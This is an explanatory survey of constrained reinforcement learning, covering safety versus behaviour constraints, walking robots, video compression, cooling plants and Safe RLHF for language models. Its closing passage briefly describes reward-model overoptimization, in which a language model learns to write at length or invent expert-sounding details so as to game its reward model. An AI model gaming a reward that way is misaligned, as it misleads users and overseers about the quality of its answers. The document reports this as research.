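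|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Informed fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| New constrained method | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Both sets of fixed weights produced cars that made more progress but broke more rules than the starting model. Both constrained methods produced cars that made less progress and broke fewer rules, and their overall scores were higher. On a second set of scenes, which tested whether the car could recover from a bad position, PPO-Lagrangian scored slightly higher than the new method. The comparison included only two sets of fixed weights, however, and a longer search might have found better ones.

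Girgis and colleagues also found that a learning algorithm can distort the weight a multiplier is meant to set. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same scene and rescales their scores to a standard spread. If the reward and costs are combined before rescaling, a term whose scores vary widely between attempts counts for more than its multiplier indicates. In one run, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the car still missed the target and kept improving its progress instead. Rescaling each term separately before combining them fixed this, raising the share of scenes in which the car stayed in the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%.

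Even so, the new method missed all three of its 99% targets on the test scenes. The model planned a route that left the drivable area in about 7% of the scenes, seven times the limit it was trained to meet.

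## How do the two uses of constraints differ in practice?

The driving model that planned routes off the drivable area in 7% of scenes hurt nobody, because the benchmark involved no moving car. On a public road, the same rate would be intolerable. The formula for the constraint is identical in both settings, so an engineer has to look at the circumstances to decide which method to use and how to judge the result:

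| | Safety of a machine near people | Ordinary behaviour in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| When the limit has to hold | From the first step of learning | In the finished agent |
| Effect of one violation | Possibly an injury | Usually none |
| Number of constraints | Often one in research | Several, which may interfere with one another |
| Who sets the limit | Engineers, from knowledge of what causes harm | A designer, from how the behaviour looks |
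| Measure of success | Violations over the whole of training, then return | The finished agent's rates, and whether it does the task |

### Where the engineering changes

Roy and colleagues observe that most research on constrained Markov decision processes tries to keep the agent within its limits throughout exploration. They set that aim aside and judged their agent on separate tests. For safety, Ray and colleagues instead recommend a cost rate that covers everything the agent does while learning.

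How informative an average is depends on the effect of a single violation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and that a smooth penalty may not be able to represent it. When a game character walks in lava, each extra step has much the same effect, so a designer loses little by counting steps.

In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all of a task's hazards into one cost, so an agent could stay within the limit with any mixture of them. This would not work for Roy and colleagues' Arena. If they had limited the total of the five behaviours to 53%, the sum of the separate limits, a character that never jumped or looked away could have spent half its time in lava. The single constraint is a research convenience, though, and safety tasks can also need separate limits, as with a robot that may occasionally brush against a wall but must never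 hit a child.

Limits for task specification and limits for safety come from different kinds of knowledge. A game designer who dislikes how a trained character behaves can change the limit and train it again. An engineer has to know before a robot arm moves how hard it may press on a patient, and can't learn this by watching the agent. Benchmarks tend to hide this difference. Tomilin and colleagues applied the same limit of 25 to contact with hazards, a humanoid's speed and a spider robot's forbidden footsteps. The number is useful for comparing algorithms, but it can't represent an acceptable amount of harm in all of these tasks.

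### One training run, judged two ways

Suppose a designer limits a behaviour to 1% of steps and trains an agent for 10 million steps. The behaviour occurs 20% of the time in the first 3 million steps and 1% of the time in the next 7 million. The average over the whole run is

(0.20 × 3 + 0.01 × 7) / 10 = 0.067, or 6.7%.

The run succeeds as task specification, because the finished agent does what the designer asked, but it fails badly as safe exploration. The agent committed 670,000 violations, whereas a rate of 1% throughout would have allowed 100,000.

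Researchers have proposed several other ways to count violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the share of training episodes that exceed the limit and the average excess in those episodes. *CSPO* counts the rounds over the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts how many times during training the agent reaches its goal without breaking any constraint, which combines safety and task success in one number.

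To apply them all to the same run, suppose that each episode lasts 1,000 steps, with exactly 200 violations in every early episode and 10 in every later one:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Finished agent's rate | 1%, which meets the limit |
| Average rate over all of training | 6.7% |
| Training episodes over the limit | 30% |
| Average excess in those episodes | 190 steps |
| Training rounds over the limit, after the first 30% | 0% |
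| Episodes that reach the goal without breaking the limit | At most 7,000 of 10,000 |

This run is perfect by the measure that excludes the first 30% of training, because the bad period ends at exactly that point. An engineer could reasonably use that measure to check whether a trained agent has become stable, but not to assess how much damage it did while learning.

An average over training also has a weakness, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, because a much longer run can "average away" what happened at the start. If this agent continued at a 1% violation rate until it had trained for 57 million steps, its average would fall to 2%, but the 600,000 early violations would still have happened. When violations cause physical harm, the total is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

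*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) raises another objection to the average, that it treats consecutive unsafe steps the same as isolated ones. Its proposed measure takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, as a share of the episode's length, and averages the worst cases. In the early part of the example, the 200 violations would score 20% if they were all consecutive and 0.1% if no two were.

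They tested it on a simple task in which an agent earns more the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. The best safe policy has to find a corridor leading inward. Episodes last up to 50 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit is 5 per episode. These are some of the results from the hardest version:

| Method | Finished agent's cost (limit 5) | Unsafe steps in training | Longest unsafe stretch, first third of training | Longest unsafe stretch, last third |
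|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8.28 | 11% | 47% | 20% |
| Soft actor-critic with a barrier penalty | 0 | 11% | 45% | 56% |
| Soft actor-critic with a limit on the worse half of outcomes | 0.01 | 11% | 56% | 50% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.00 | 21% | 42% | 19% |

CPO and two other methods had the same rate of unsafe steps in training, but only the other two produced a finished agent well within the limit. A game designer would reject CPO here, but someone worried about long violations during training might prefer it, because its unsafe stretches became much shorter while those of the other two did not. The comparison was also biased against CPO, because its figures are the worst of ten episodes in each batch, while the other two methods collected only one episode at a time.

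The last row shows that the new measure can be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had the shortest unsafe stretches late in training because it had settled on a direct path across the forbidden zone that took nine steps every time. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading their measure alongside the ordinary cost. They ran each method only three times, so the differences between methods are less certain than the fact that the measures give conflicting results.

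### The choice of method

Wachi and colleagues advise engineers to ask, before choosing an algorithm, when the agent needs to be safe. Their survey lists 18 algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, only one of them with a proof of safety during training. Of the eight it lists for a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step, seven have such a proof. The popular Lagrangian methods are in the first group, so an engineer who picks one is in effect choosing to have safety judged on the finished agent.

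Roy and colleagues' bootstrap constraint gives extra weight to the main task until the agent succeeds at it. This deliberately lets the agent pass through policies that break the limits on the way to better ones that keep them. In a simulator, these violations only use up computing time. On a robot near people, running a policy that breaks the limits would mean that someone had allowed the robot to exceed them.

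A robot that has to stay within its limits while it learns needs another way to improve on the cautious policy it starts with. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe but mediocre policy and uses it as a backup. At each step, the software adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot took the proposed action and then switched to the backup. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, an estimate of 5 brings the total to 9 and the action goes ahead, but an estimate of 7 brings it to 11 and the backup takes over.

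The robot does its risky exploration inside a learned model of the world, where mistakes are harmless. An episode in the model ends whenever the backup would step in, and the robot then receives only the reward the backup is expected to earn. The robot therefore learns to avoid needing the backup wherever it can safely earn more. As real data makes the model more accurate, the estimates become less pessimistic and the set of permitted policies grows.

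Wendl and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. The backup came from a simulator. Across five training runs on the real track, the car ended with roughly twice the backup's reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout. In their simulated tests, they reported the largest cost at any point in training, which is a suitable measure when early violations matter.

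The proof requires prior knowledge in the form of a backup that is safe under every plausible model of the robot, and known bounds on how sharply the robot's motion and costs can change. The car's software estimated its own uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which worked but isn't covered by those bounds. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost of each episode. A game designer has no reason to supply this prior knowledge, because a game character can fall into lava any number of times without real harm.

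Staying safe during training can also require more data. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a method that tries to keep every policy safe as it learns. With 10 episodes per estimate, violations during training stayed below 0.4%, and with 400 episodes there were none. In the same study, an ordinary method with adjustable multipliers violated the constraint significantly. In other cases, safety comes with poor task performance. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), the method with the fewest total violations never reached an acceptable reward.

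### Learning in a simulator, working among people

Many robots don't fit either column of the first table, because they learn in a simulator and then work near people. Violations during training harm nobody, but the trained agent has to be safe in the real world, which differs from the simulator. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) notes that training against the worst possible mismatch tends to make policies too cautious. It proposes a policy that lets the operator adjust its risk tolerance after deployment.

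A robot trained in simulation can remain safe in the real world while getting worse at its task. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trained a wheeled robot in simulation with a limit on its worst outcomes, then tested it in 500 laboratory trials. The safety rate was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the real robot, while the success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. The robot's caution left a margin for noisy sensors and delayed motors, but there was no such margin for reaching goals. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulator, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar building. About four of the 500 trials were also unsafe, a rate that may be acceptable for a small robot in a laboratory but not for a car.

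*SPiDR* (2025) also trained entirely in simulation and met its safety constraints from the start on two real robots. Results like these weaken part of Ray and colleagues' case for safe exploration, because they had predicted that training would move out of simulators. When training stays in simulation, the finished agent's record is the right measure even for safety, provided that somebody checks it on the real machine. If the robot keeps learning in the real world, as the race car did, violations during training matter again.

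Learning from recorded data is similar. Wachi and colleagues point out that it is harmless in itself, because the agent doesn't act in the world until training is over.

### Comfort and wear

Some limits are partly about safety. Eckel and colleagues give the example of a heating system that should minimize energy use while keeping people comfortable. A slightly cold room is a nuisance in an office but may be dangerous in a nursing home. An hour of cold is worse than sixty separate minutes spread over a week, so their measure of unbroken violations suits this problem better than an average does. If the system learns in an occupied building, its mistakes while learning also affect the occupants.

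Wear depends on the total number of excessive loads over a machine's life, including its training. One excessive load on a robot's joint may do no visible damage, but thousands of them can ruin it. If the behaviour in the worked example were overloading a real joint, the 670,000 overloads would matter more than the 1% rate at the end. In a simulator, they would matter only as a warning about how the finished robot might behave.

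### Should one list contain both kinds?

Training with both kinds of constraint at once has an advantage because requirements interact. A robot that first learns to walk gracefully may have to relearn how to walk when somebody adds a safety limit. A designer also cannot always tell from a requirement's wording which kind of constraint it is. In Roy and colleagues' game, for example, touching lava does no more harm than looking away from a marker, even though lava sounds like a safety hazard.

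Problems arise when the software or the engineer treats safety constraints and task constraints alike. If two constraints conflict, the Lagrangian method raises the multipliers on both, without giving a rule about protecting people priority over one about gait. Calian and colleagues' method softens constraints that the agent can't meet, which is sensible for a task constraint but dangerous for a limit on collisions.

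The two uses also call for different scoring. Ray and colleagues rank agents first by whether they meet every limit. If a character must watch a marker 90% of the time, one that watches it 89% of the time and always reaches its goal ranks below one that meets the limit by standing still. This ordering makes sense if the missing percentage point is a risk of injury, but a game designer would not accept it.

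Tomilin and colleagues report the percentage of tasks on which each algorithm was "safe". One of the eight tasks requires a spider robot to walk with certain legs off the ground, and it counts for 12.5 percentage points, as much as a task with hazards. A reader who sees only the overall percentage can't tell whether an algorithm failed to avoid obstacles or walked on the wrong legs.

A reasonable compromise is to train on one list of constraints but mark the safety items, report them separately, and enforce the critical ones outside the learned policy. *Agentic RSR* (2026) divides the work roughly this way. A robot's policy carries over the task steps that worked in simulation, along with notes on what to try or avoid. A separate mechanism on the real robot checks the camera calibration, limits the robot's actions, and keeps it inside a safe workspace. The robot doesn't carry out any action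 that breaks those rules. The designer could still include the workspace in the training constraints, for example by limiting time near its edge to 1%, so that the policy rarely needs correcting. If the robot then spends 2% of its time there, the designer needs to improve the specification, but the robot still stops at the edge.

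## Where have engineers specified behaviour with constraints?

Engineers who build walking robots often use constraints for both safety and style. Walking badly can damage a robot's motors, but a robot may drag its feet even when it walks safely. Other engineers have used constraints to save power, compress video and cool buildings.

### Twelve weights or three

A reward for a walking robot often has ten or more terms, each with its own weight. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, compared a reward of this kind with a version that keeps three terms and turns most of the others into constraints. They designed both for Raibo, a four-legged robot at the Korean university KAIST. These are the twelve original terms and their closest matches in the constrained version:

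| Term in the original reward | Constrained version | Limit for Raibo |
|---|---|---|
| Following speed commands | Reward | |
| Smooth actions | Reward | |
| Joint torque | Reward, plus a constraint on exceeding the motors' range | 2.5% of readings |
| Joint velocity | Constraint on exceeding the motors' range | 2.5% of readings |
| Joint acceleration | No direct match | |
| Body contact | Constraint on touching anything except with the feet | 2.5% of the time |
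| Time feet spend in the air | Constraint on departing from the planned gait | 25% of readings |
| Foot slippage | Constraint on the average speed of feet on the ground | 0.2 m/s |
| Foot clearance | Constraint on the average height of a raised foot | At least 7 cm |
| Normal posture | Constraint on joint angles outside a chosen range | 2.5% of readings |
| Hip movement | The same constraint on joint angles | |
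| Unwanted body movement | Constraint on average speed in directions nobody commanded | 0.35 m/s |

Three more constraints stop the robot from lifting its feet too high, tilting or sinking too far, and moving its left and right sides differently. That makes eleven constraints, and the number of weights falls from twelve to three.

The engineer still has at least as many numbers to choose, because each constraint needs a limit and some also need a range. But many of these numbers are easy to find. The software reads the motors' ranges from the robot's description file, five of the constraints share the same 2.5% limit, and a foot 7 centimetres off the ground is easy to picture. Others took experimenting. Kim and colleagues set the limits on slipping and unwanted body movement after looking at logs from training runs, the kind of trial that Roy and colleagues wanted to avoid. They chose the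 range of the hip joints for the humanoid robot Atlas by watching online videos of it.

They trained the robots with an interior-point method, which normally needs a policy that already meets every limit. An untrained robot doesn't have one, so Kim and colleagues gave each violated constraint a temporary limit slightly above its present cost. If the robot's body touches the ground 20% of the time and the real limit is 2.5%, the temporary limit is

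20% + 0.02 × 2.5% = 20.05%.

The steep penalty near this limit pushes the rate down, which lowers the next temporary limit, and this continues until the real limit applies.

The same design worked for seven simulated robots with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. Between robots, Kim and colleagues changed only the torque weight, one of three weights, and scaled a few limits to the robot's size. They still had to tune the torque weight by trial and error. It ranged from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah, even though the software corrected for mass separately.

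They also applied the settings tuned for Raibo to Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs. Anymal C walked well with constraints, but with the twelve-term reward it followed commands poorly and moved its joints far from their normal positions. This is good evidence that limits carry over between robots better than weights do, since a penalty that is large for one robot may be tiny for another.

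On Raibo itself, however, the controller trained with the twelve-term reward followed speed commands more accurately, with an average error of 0.36 against 0.50 for the constrained controller. Kim and colleagues traced the difference to the formula they had used to reward accuracy. A different formula reduced the constrained controller's error to 0.37, but they had to choose new weights for it, so the constrained method still depended on its weights, although it had fewer of them.

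### Sixty limits on a small robot

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) used a much longer list of constraints for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. The list has more than 60 entries because each joint and foot counts separately. Some protect the hardware, for example by limiting the torque at each joint to 3 newton-metres and the force of each footstep to 50 newtons. Others describe style, such as a constraint that the body should tilt by no more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) on flat ground.

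"CaT" is short for "constraints as terminations". When the robot breaks a limit in training, the algorithm acts as if the episode had some chance of ending there, with no further reward. The simulated robot actually carries on, and the algorithm simply scales down its reward from that point. Suppose a joint applies 3.5 newton-metres, which is 0.5 too many, and the worst recent excess was 2. If the designer has set the maximum chance of ending at 25%, the chance for this violation is

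25% × 0.5 / 2 = 6.25%,

so the rewards from then on count for 6.25% less.

This takes only a few lines of code and no Lagrange multipliers, but the designer can't state how often the robot may exceed a torque limit, which is part of what makes a constraint useful. How often it does depends on the maximum chance of ending, which the designer picks in advance, much like a fixed penalty. Chane-Sane and colleagues set this maximum at 100% for collisions and hard footsteps, and raised it from 5% to 25% during training for the other constraints. When they used 100% for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, possibly because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit.

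"Constraints as Terminations" compares its method, CaT, with its own version of P3O, another constrained method, in simulation. The robot trained with CaT earned more reward (683 against 593) and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for the robot trained with P3O. The paper doesn't compare CaT with an ordinary reward made up of many terms.

Other engineers have since used CaT for walking with vision and for pushing objects, according to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026). The paper favours CaT over Lagrangian methods partly because Lagrangian methods need a separate prediction of future cost for each constraint and become less stable as constraints are added. Kim and colleagues reduced the first problem by predicting all the costs with a single network, which needed a tenth as many parameters as separate networks.

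### Humanoids

Two-legged robots are harder to constrain than four-legged ones. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) explains that fewer policies can satisfy a humanoid's limits, so settings that work on four legs often make it overcautious or stop it from learning. The paper calls constrained learning on real humanoids an open challenge. Its method limits jerky movement at every step, separately for the upper and lower body, and the resulting motions transferred to a Unitree G1 humanoid. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) moved a policy from simulation to Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on points instead of flat feet.

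In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a child-sized humanoid robot called BRUCE with constraints on its energy use and the symmetry of its steps. They rewarded it for following speed commands and staying stable. They tried four constrained algorithms and chose PPO-Lagrangian, with which BRUCE used the least energy. It used about 2.3 times as much energy with ordinary PPO, and about six times as much with a conventional controller that plans each movement from a model of the robot.

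An engineer who wants a robot to use as little energy as possible has no obvious limit to set. Huang and colleagues found theirs by adjusting it in steps. They still had to tune a number, but a limit in units of energy is easier to interpret than a reward weight.

Engineers have replaced the reward most completely for Sony's six-legged robot Tachyon 3, which learned to stand up using constraints alone. Ishihara and colleagues compared their constraints with five hand-designed rewards, none of which got the simulated robot into the right final pose. The comparison was uneven because the rewards covered only the position and speed of the robot's joints and whether it fell, whereas the constraints also covered floor contact and tilt. The researchers say that some other reward might work.

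### Requiring enough performance

Constrained reinforcement learning usually maximises performance within a limit on cost. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, reversed this by requiring a certain level of performance and minimising effort. They wanted to stop agents from switching their motors rapidly between full forward and full reverse, which may earn a high reward in simulation but wears out a real machine.

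One test used a realistic simulation of Minitaur, a four-legged robot. The robot had to move at a chosen speed while using as little power as possible, with an extra penalty when its legs hit its body. For comparison, Bohez and colleagues trained agents with four fixed penalty weights and gave no reward for going faster than the target. With a target of 0.5 metres per second, the results were:

| Weight on the penalty | Average speed (m/s) | Average penalty (W) |
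|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 61 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 251 |
| 0.0003 | 0.63 | 333 |
| 0.0001 | 0.76 | 808 |
| Adjusted by the constraint | 0.55 | 143 |

The robot stood still with the largest weight, and with the others it went too fast and used more power than the constrained robot. A weight between 0.001 and 0.003 might have done better, since neighbouring weights differed by a factor of about three. The constrained robot's advantage depended on the target speed. At 0.1 metres per second, the robot with a weight of 0.001 had a lower penalty than the constrained one, though it was slightly too slow.

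A robot can average 0.5 metres per second by alternating between a sprint and a crawl. Training with a single Lagrange multiplier produced large swings like these. Bohez and colleagues therefore trained a network to output a multiplier for each state, which kept the robot much closer to its target speed.

In a simulation of a humanoid standing up, the constrained agent used about 80% less control effort than one trained on the benchmark's original reward, and performed equally well. When the humanoid had to walk, it saved effort partly by slowing down, and its score fell from 0.96 to 0.87. The designers had required a score of only 0.9, so the agent gained nothing by reaching 0.96. Setting a required level of performance suits tasks where exceeding that level is worth little.

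### A different limit for every video

Video compression has a natural constraint because a streaming service has to fit each video into a certain amount of data per second, called the bitrate. The encoder chooses how coarsely to store each frame. If it uses too much of the available data on a quiet opening scene, the action at the end will look poor.

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, to make these choices. The goal was to maximise picture quality while keeping the bitrate at or below a user-set target between 256 and 768 kilobits per second.

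Mandhane and colleagues first tried the Lagrangian method, which did badly even after several rounds of tuning. A video of a person talking in front of a still background needs far less data than one of a football match, so the right multiplier differs between videos and between targets. The Lagrangian agent came within 5% of the target bitrate in fewer than 1% of cases, and exceeded it by more than 5% in a quarter of all cases. They did not report trying multipliers that vary with the state, which Bohez and colleagues had used.

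They had the agent compete with its own record. For each training video and target, the software keeps a running average of the agent's past quality and of how far it went over the target. If the new attempt and the past average are both within the target, the agent earns +1 for better quality and −1 for worse. Otherwise, the reward depends only on how the new excess compares with the past average. An agent that averaged 20 kilobits per second over the target earns +1 for going only 10 over, whatever the picture quality. The agent therefore learns to meet the target first and then to improve the picture, without anyone choosing a weight.

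They tested the agent on 3,062 five-second clips, each at nine target bitrates, against the standard controller in the widely used libvpx encoder:

| Controller | Data saved at equal quality | Over the target | More than 5% over | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | | 64% | 6.1% | 71% |
| Self-competing agent | 4.7% | 20% | 2.0% | 84% |
| The same, with a small bitrate penalty | 6.3% | 16% | 2.3% | 70% |

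The largest reduction in data use came from adding a fixed penalty alongside the constraint. The first agent gained nothing by using less data than its target allowed, even when the extra data barely improved the picture. A penalty of 0.005 per kilobit, based on the typical trade-off between quality and data in the training videos, encouraged smaller files while the target remained a requirement.

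### Eighty-three rules for a cooling system

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water from a central plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane trained an agent to run two of these plants. The agent had to use as little energy as possible while respecting 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, such as temperatures and flow rates.

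Every five minutes, the software generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the constraints on actions. For each combination, neural networks predict the energy use and the 24 constrained measurements. The software adds a margin for uncertainty, discards any combination predicted to break a limit, and usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. This works more like a safety filter than the Lagrangian method, because it applies the limits to each decision rather than to an average.

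Luo and colleagues would have accepted small violations of the limits on measurements, which penalties could have allowed, but they found it very hard to get anyone to supply specific penalty values.

The constraints weren't easy to write down either. A facility manager could recognise a problem on sight, but had never had to list every possible problem in advance. Some of the rules conflicted, which left the agent with no permitted action. Trane's existing controller sometimes did things the agent was forbidden to do, so the engineers relaxed those limits.

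Luo and colleagues tested the agent for three months at each site, switching daily between it and Trane's controller. Adjusted for weather and demand, energy use was 9% lower with the agent at a university and 13% lower at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as evidence from two live field experiments rather than from a broad, lasting deployment.

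### Did constraints save any tuning?

Kim and colleagues are the only ones in this group who counted rounds of tuning with and without constraints. They started with a simulated robot that earned reward for moving forward with little torque. It had three faults: its body kept touching things, its feet slipped, and it didn't trot. They fixed the faults one at a time, first by adding weighted terms to the reward and then by adding constraints:

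| | Rounds of tuning | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip | Wrong gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 0.94 | 32% | 1.10 m/s | 50% |
| With added weights | 9 | 0.87 | 0% | 0.12 m/s | 3% |
| With constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0% | 0.09 m/s | 2.4% |

Each constraint worked the first time. The weights took longer because they had to be large, between 1,000 and 10,000, and Kim and colleagues started two of the three at 1. If they had started all three at 10,000, the same steps would have taken four rounds. They were also comparing their own method with an alternative on a single example. The experiment shows clearly why a limit is easier to set than a weight, but we can't infer from it how much time an experienced engineer would save.

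The other evidence is weaker. Chane-Sane and colleagues write that constraints greatly simplify reward engineering, but they didn't measure the work involved. Bohez and colleagues compared the resulting robots but not the labour of making them. Huang and colleagues replaced a search for weights with a search for a limit. In the cooling project, agreeing on the constraints took considerable time, though agreeing on a penalty for each of the 24 measurements might have taken longer.

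### Did the real machines keep to their limits?

Kim and colleagues collected about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo as it walked outdoors. Joint angles were out of range in 0.7% of readings, joint velocities in 0.1% and torques in 0.2%. These rates were all well below the 2.5% limit, even though the policy on the real robot had never trained with the constraints. It had learned to imitate another policy that had, using only information available from the robot's sensors. The team directly verified only these three constraints, so the data don't show whether Raibo kept to its limits on slipping or foot clearance.

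Chane-Sane and colleagues tested Solo-12 on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. They tried three versions, with 160 attempts each:

| Version | Successful attempts | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed command as a reward, style limits only on flat ground | 79% | 0.5% |
| Speed command as a constraint, style limits only on flat ground | 91% | 1.7% |
| Style limits everywhere | 34% | 3.7% |

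A style constraint that required the robot to keep its body level made sense on flat ground but caused most attempts to fail elsewhere, because a robot that must stay level can't easily climb. When the speed command was also made a constraint, the robot climbed stairs sideways more readily but exceeded its torque limit more often. We can't say whether the 1.7% violation rate is acceptable, because CaT doesn't let the designer set a permitted rate.

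Bohez and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm, which had to move a small cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. The visibility requirement is similar to Roy and colleagues' requirement that a character watch a marker. The arm learned first to keep the cube in view and then to reach the target, going around obstacles and turning its wrist toward the camera. The evidence that it met the 95% requirement comes from a neural network's estimates of future visibility, which are weaker evidence than a count of the frames in which the camera saw the cube.

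The cooling agent stayed within most of its limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Where both kept breaking the same limits, the engineers concluded that some of those limits were too tight and changed them. The plants' existing controller also took over whenever the agent had no safe action, a safeguard that the robots' policies lacked.

Most of these robots learned in simulation. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) notes that no constrained method had yet guaranteed that a robot would almost never break its constraints while learning to walk. Its method changes the reward weights as the robot nears a limit, and the paper tests it on a four-legged robot that learns in the real world.

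## What do constraints do in the training of language models?

Unlike the torque on a robot's knee, the helpfulness or harmfulness of a chatbot's answer can't be measured with a sensor. Developers of language models often train a second network to score the answers instead, so a limit on harm is in practice a limit on that network's scores.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat this as a Markov decision process, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the policy is the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If a program can check the answer, as with many maths problems, the result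 of that check can be the reward instead. With either kind of reward, training has competing aims. A refusal is harmless but doesn't help, and working through a problem at length may improve the answer but takes more computation.

### Helpfulness within a limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, describe their method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal. Workers who had to pick one "better" answer would weigh helpfulness against harm differently. Dai and colleagues therefore had them rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where a safe answer posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

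The reward model R learned the helpfulness rankings with the usual formula,

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The cost model C learned which answers were more harmful in the same way. It also learned the safety labels, by comparing each answer with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero:

P(A is unsafe) = σ(C(A)).

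An answer with a cost of 2 therefore has an 88% chance of being unsafe, and an answer with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance.

The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning couldn't easily enforce that. They settled for an average over prompts and answers:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

The designer chooses d, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. The Lagrangian method then combines the two scores.

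The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. In each round the model answered prompts, workers labelled the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before training the language model again. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that had produced unsafe answers.

Human workers found that the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, they would prefer the final model's answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

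The fall in harmful answers doesn't show how much the constraint contributed, because it also came from three rounds of new prompts and labels. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than the constrained method did.

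Some of the benefit came from asking workers two questions instead of one. Workers agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. A model trained on the single preference became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less.

### Repairs to the method

Later work has adopted this formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained RLHF objective and reuses reward and cost models from the same project. Much of the later work tries to make trained models meet the limit more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and extends the method to provide a high-confidence guarantee.

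*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the theory behind the multiplier guarantees only the average of the policies produced during training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't useful. The can-collecting robot illustrates the danger, since it alternated between always and never searching on a low battery. The paper returns to a fixed penalty but applies it only to the excess over the limit. This avoids much of the usual difficulty with fixed penalties, because the weight only has to be large enough, not exactly right. For the robot, any penalty above two-thirds of a can per excess rescue makes operating exactly at the limit the best choice.

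*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps one multiplier for each constrained aim but changes the updates so that the final model converges, not only the average of the models produced during training.

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the model writes several answers to a prompt, and software picks one by its reward minus λ times its cost. The software sets λ so that the average cost meets the limit, which is an easy problem with one unknown. This version's results were close to those of methods that retrain the model. Another version, which steers the model token by token, is a heuristic and lacks the same link to the constrained problem.

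### Stopping before a score misleads

Training a language model against a reward model can make its answers worse, even when harm is not a concern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained a second one on its labels. Pushing the second model's score too high can lower the first model's score. A language model may learn, for example, to write too much or to invent details that make it sound expert.

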